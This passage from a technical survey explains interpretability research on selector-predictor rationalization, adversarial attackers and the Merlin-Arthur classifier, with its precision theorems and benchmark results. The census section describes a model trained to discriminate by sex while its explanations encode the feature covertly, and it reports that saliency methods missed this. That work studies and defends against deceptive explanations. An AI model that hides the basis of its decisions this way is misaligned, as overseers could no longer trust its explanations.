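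Wäldchen and colleagues also found a code that passes the third-network test. In a set of four short film reviews, the selector uses the word "The" to signal that the meaning of "good" or "bad" is reversed. Each selected feature and each remainder occurs once in each class, so neither is informative by itself, but the predictor can still label all four reviews correctly.

### Spurious correlations from a clean dataset

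Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that a selector may create misleading correlations without being rewarded for it. They trained a selector to pick about 10% of the words in each beer review, in connected runs, with no reward for helping the predictor, so its choices were essentially random. A predictor trained on these fragments still predicted the reviewer's opinion of the aroma with about 95% accuracy. A predictor trained on full reviews was correct on only about 58% of the same fragments.

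Liu and colleagues conclude that the fragments contained little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns. That is probably right, but these numbers don't show that the selector created the patterns. The first predictor's 95% did not carry over well to validation reviews, as we would expect if it had memorised its training fragments. The second predictor's 58% may also understate the sentiment in the fragments, because that predictor had never trained on them. Yu and colleagues trained a predictor on a random 10% of the words in reviews labelled for appearance, and it reached 65.7%.

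Their second test is more convincing. Liu and colleagues train an attacker, another selector, to pick parts of a text that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can fool it by picking a full stop from a negative review. This would be harder if the predictor relied on praise, which most negative reviews lack. Against the standard method, the attacker succeeded very often.

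The remedy uses the attacker's selections as training examples. The predictor receives an extra penalty,

−½ log p(positive) − ½ log p(negative)

which is smallest when it gives both labels a probability of one half. The attacker's success rate then fell to about 50%.

Some reviews contain both praise and criticism, so the attacker will sometimes select real evidence, and the penalty will make the predictor less certain about it. Liu and colleagues show that this does limited harm. If real praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, the predictor still assigns it at least a 0.75 probability of being positive. In the worst case, half of the examples push the probability towards 1 and half towards 0.5, for an average of 0.75.

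They measured the explanations by F1, which combines the share of selected words that people had marked with the share of marked words that the selector found. On the beer reviews, F1 rose in all nine comparisons with the standard method, by between 0.9 and 9.0 points. The largest gain was on hotel reviews labelled for service, where F1 rose from 33.5 to 47.1. Accuracy on that task was 97.5% before the change and 97.0% after, so it did not reveal that the original explanations were poor. Each text result comes from a single training run, and the experiments covered text and graphs but not images.

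### Adding a "don't know" option

The Merlin-Arthur classifier of Wäldchen and colleagues also has an adversary, but is backed by a theorem. The name comes from a type of interactive proof in which a verifier checks evidence from an untrusted source. Arthur is the predictor, Merlin is the helpful selector, and Morgana is the adversary, which selects features to make Arthur give the wrong label. Arthur isn't told which of the two selected a feature, and may answer "don't know".

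In the boat example, Arthur first learns to answer "boat" for sea and "island" for sky. Morgana exploits this by sending the sky from a boat photograph. Arthur can avoid the error by answering "don't know" to both sea and sky, but then Merlin can no longer use them to signal the class. Merlin has to send a feature that Morgana cannot find in the other class, such as the boat.

As Gupta and colleagues did for saliency methods, Wäldchen and colleagues measure completeness and soundness. Completeness here is the share of images that Arthur labels correctly from Merlin's selection. Soundness is the share for which Arthur either gives the correct label or answers "don't know" when Morgana tries to get a wrong one. Neither measure is enough alone, because the sea-and-sky code has perfect completeness and an Arthur that always answered "don't know" would have perfect soundness.

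### The min-max theorem

Let c(x) be the correct class of image x, either 1 or −1. M(x) is Merlin's selection, M̂(x) is Morgana's, and A is Arthur's answer, with 0 for "don't know". Arthur fails on an image if it does not give the correct class for Merlin's selection, or if it gives the wrong class for Morgana's. For a given Merlin, the error with the best possible Arthur and the best possible Morgana is

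ε = min over A, max over M̂ of Pr[A(M(x)) ≠ c(x) or A(M̂(x)) = −c(x)]

The theorem guarantees a set D′, containing at least a share 1 − ε of the data, in which Merlin's selections determine the class:

for all x and y in D′: if x contains M(y), then c(x) = c(y)

The proof takes the best Arthur and Morgana and lets D′ be the images on which Arthur does not fail. Suppose Merlin selects a feature from a boat photograph in D′, and an island photograph in D′ contains the same feature. Arthur labels the boat photograph correctly, so it must answer "boat" when it receives this feature. Morgana could therefore send the feature from the island photograph and get the answer "boat". Arthur would then fail on the island photograph, so that photograph could not be in D′, which is a contradiction.

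For the sea-and-sky code, ε is one half. Arthur can accept sea as proof of a boat and reject sky, but it then fails on every island. The theorem guarantees only that the code is informative within half of the data. That half can consist entirely of boats, so any feature in it trivially determines the class.

### Fruit and fish

Wäldchen and colleagues use a small example to show why the theorem's guarantee has to leave out some images in the dataset. The example has 14 images, with six different fish and six different fruits.

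| Class | Six images | One image |
|---|---|---|
| First | One fish each | All six fruits |
| Second | One fruit each | All six fish |

Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, whenever the image has one, and Arthur answers with the matching class. This fails only on the two crowded images, so ε is 2/14, or 1/7. But any particular fish appears in exactly one image of each class, so by itself it gives no information about the class. Its precision, the chance that an image containing it has the same label as the one Merlin took it from, is 0.5. Without the two crowded images, every fish appears only in the first class, and the precision is 1.

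With more fish and fruits, the error gets as small as we like while the precision stays at 0.5. Wäldchen and colleagues call this property of a dataset asymmetric feature correlation, κ. It is large when features spread over many images of one class are concentrated in a few images of the other. Here, κ is 6.

Their second theorem includes κ and applies to the whole dataset. It also allows for an imperfect Morgana:

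precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

ε_c and ε_s are the shortfalls in completeness and soundness, taken from the worse of the two classes. α compares Morgana's success in finding convincing features with Merlin's, and B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. With both shortfalls at 1% and everything else at 1, precision is at least 98%. If κ is 6, the guarantee falls to about 93%, and if κ is 100, to about 49%.

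Researchers usually cannot measure κ for a real dataset. It is at most the number of features in an image, but that limit grows exponentially with the number of pixels if any set of pixels counts as a feature. Wäldchen (2023), in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, proves that finding the least informative features that still pass the test is NP-hard. This suggests that a selector is unlikely to find them by accident. But the result concerns the hardest cases, and Wäldchen warns that it does not rule out such deception in practice.

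### Hiding a feature in census records

Wäldchen and colleagues tested the method by trying to make it deceive. They trained the system on US census records to accept only men. Merlin could send one feature per person, with a penalty for sending "sex".

Without a soundness requirement, Merlin stopped sending "sex" and instead sent "education" for men and "working hours" for women as a code. The system discriminated as before, but the explanations looked harmless. When the researchers required soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to sending "sex" despite the penalty for doing so. With a larger penalty, it again stopped sending the feature, but accuracy fell to 45%, about what guessing would give.

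Ordinary saliency methods did not offer this protection. The researchers tested six common ones, including Integrated Gradients, by training networks to discriminate while keeping "sex" out of their explanations. Every network was over 98% accurate, and none of the explanations strongly highlighted "sex".

They also ran a version that included marital status and relationship, which correlate strongly with sex. Under the soundness requirement and the larger penalty, Merlin mostly sent "relationship", and the system identified men and women with 71% accuracy. The theorem permits this because the feature is informative about sex. The method cannot determine whether using it should count as discrimination.

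On MNIST, using two digits at a time, the researchers could estimate precision directly by counting how many images shared a selected feature. One piece of a "4" appeared in 13 images, all of them fours. The theorem's lower bound, computed assuming κ and α were unimportant, never exceeded the measured precision. It was close for large masks but much too low for small ones, partly because Arthur tended to stop identifying one of the two digits.

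### From pixels to concepts

Large photographs are much harder. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) moved the game from pixels to concepts. A frozen network first turns the image into a list of concepts, and Merlin and Morgana then select from that list. For photographs, the concepts come from CLIP, and each selection contains 32.

| Dataset | Completeness, pixels | Soundness, pixels | Completeness, concepts | Soundness, concepts |
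|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes of tiny photographs) | 15.3% | 96.3% | 83.3% | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | 35.1% | 99.7% | 67.0% | 99.9% |
| COCOLogic (photographs with logical class rules) | 42.6% | 97.7% | 75.4% | 97.9% |

The pixel version was sound but rarely gave the right answer. The concept version did far better, though part of its advantage must come from CLIP, which had already learned from a huge number of captioned images. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 76.0% on ImageNet.

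Switching to concepts also weakens the link to the theorem. Estimating precision requires the same feature to occur in several images, but CLIP gives each concept a continuous score that almost never repeats exactly. Turan and colleagues therefore treat the theorem as motivation and don't measure the guarantee in their experiments. A concept's name may also be misleading, as with the "harbour" direction that may partly represent ships.

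### Why a watermark passes

The guarantee concerns how features relate to labels in the given data. Suppose every training photograph of a horse has a watermark in one corner, and no other photograph does. Merlin can send that corner from every image, and Arthur answers "horse" if it contains the watermark and "not a horse" otherwise. Morgana cannot find a watermarked corner in a photograph without a horse, or an unmarked one in a photograph with a horse. Completeness and soundness are both perfect, ε is 0, and the precision is 1, but the model would still misclassify a horse without a watermark.

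Wäldchen and colleagues extend their result to biased datasets. A feature's precision in the real world can fall below its guaranteed value by at most d, the difference between the dataset and the world in how often images with the feature belong to the class. If a watermark appears only on horse photographs in the dataset but is unrelated to horses in the world, where half of all photographs show a horse, d is 0.5. So if Merlin selects a feature that makes no sense to a person, the dataset is probably biased. But the training does nothing to stop the model from using that feature.

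Imperfect shortcuts are different because Morgana can use the exceptions. In Wäldchen's example, Arthur accepts water as proof of a ship. If 5% of the photographs without ships show water, Morgana can mislead Arthur on all of that 5%. The metal token would be an even weaker proof of pneumonia, since most of the Mount Sinai X-rays had no pneumonia label. But the training also penalizes Arthur for relying on real medical signs that are informative but not conclusive.

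Turan and colleagues tested the effect of exceptions on CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple objects. Irrelevant properties such as a cube's grey colour correlate with the class in the training images but not in the test images. The researchers added different numbers of exceptions, which are training images without the shortcut. The baseline uses the same concepts and a similarly flexible predictor, but has no Merlin or Morgana. The table shows test accuracy.

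| Share of training images without the shortcut | Three classes, baseline | Three classes, with the game | Seven classes, baseline | Seven classes, with the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 94.2% | 90.7% | 92.2% |
| 1% | 94.8% | 97.1% | 92.7% | 94.7% |
| 5% | 96.1% | 98.9% | 95.2% | 96.2% |
| 20% | 98.1% | 98.8% | 97.0% | 97.7% |

Turan and colleagues describe their method as the most accurate in every setting, but the baseline was slightly more accurate with three classes and no exceptions, though by less than the variation between training runs. With 1% exceptions (105 images), the game was about two points more accurate in both versions. By 20%, the baseline had nearly caught up, since it could learn from the exceptions without an adversary.
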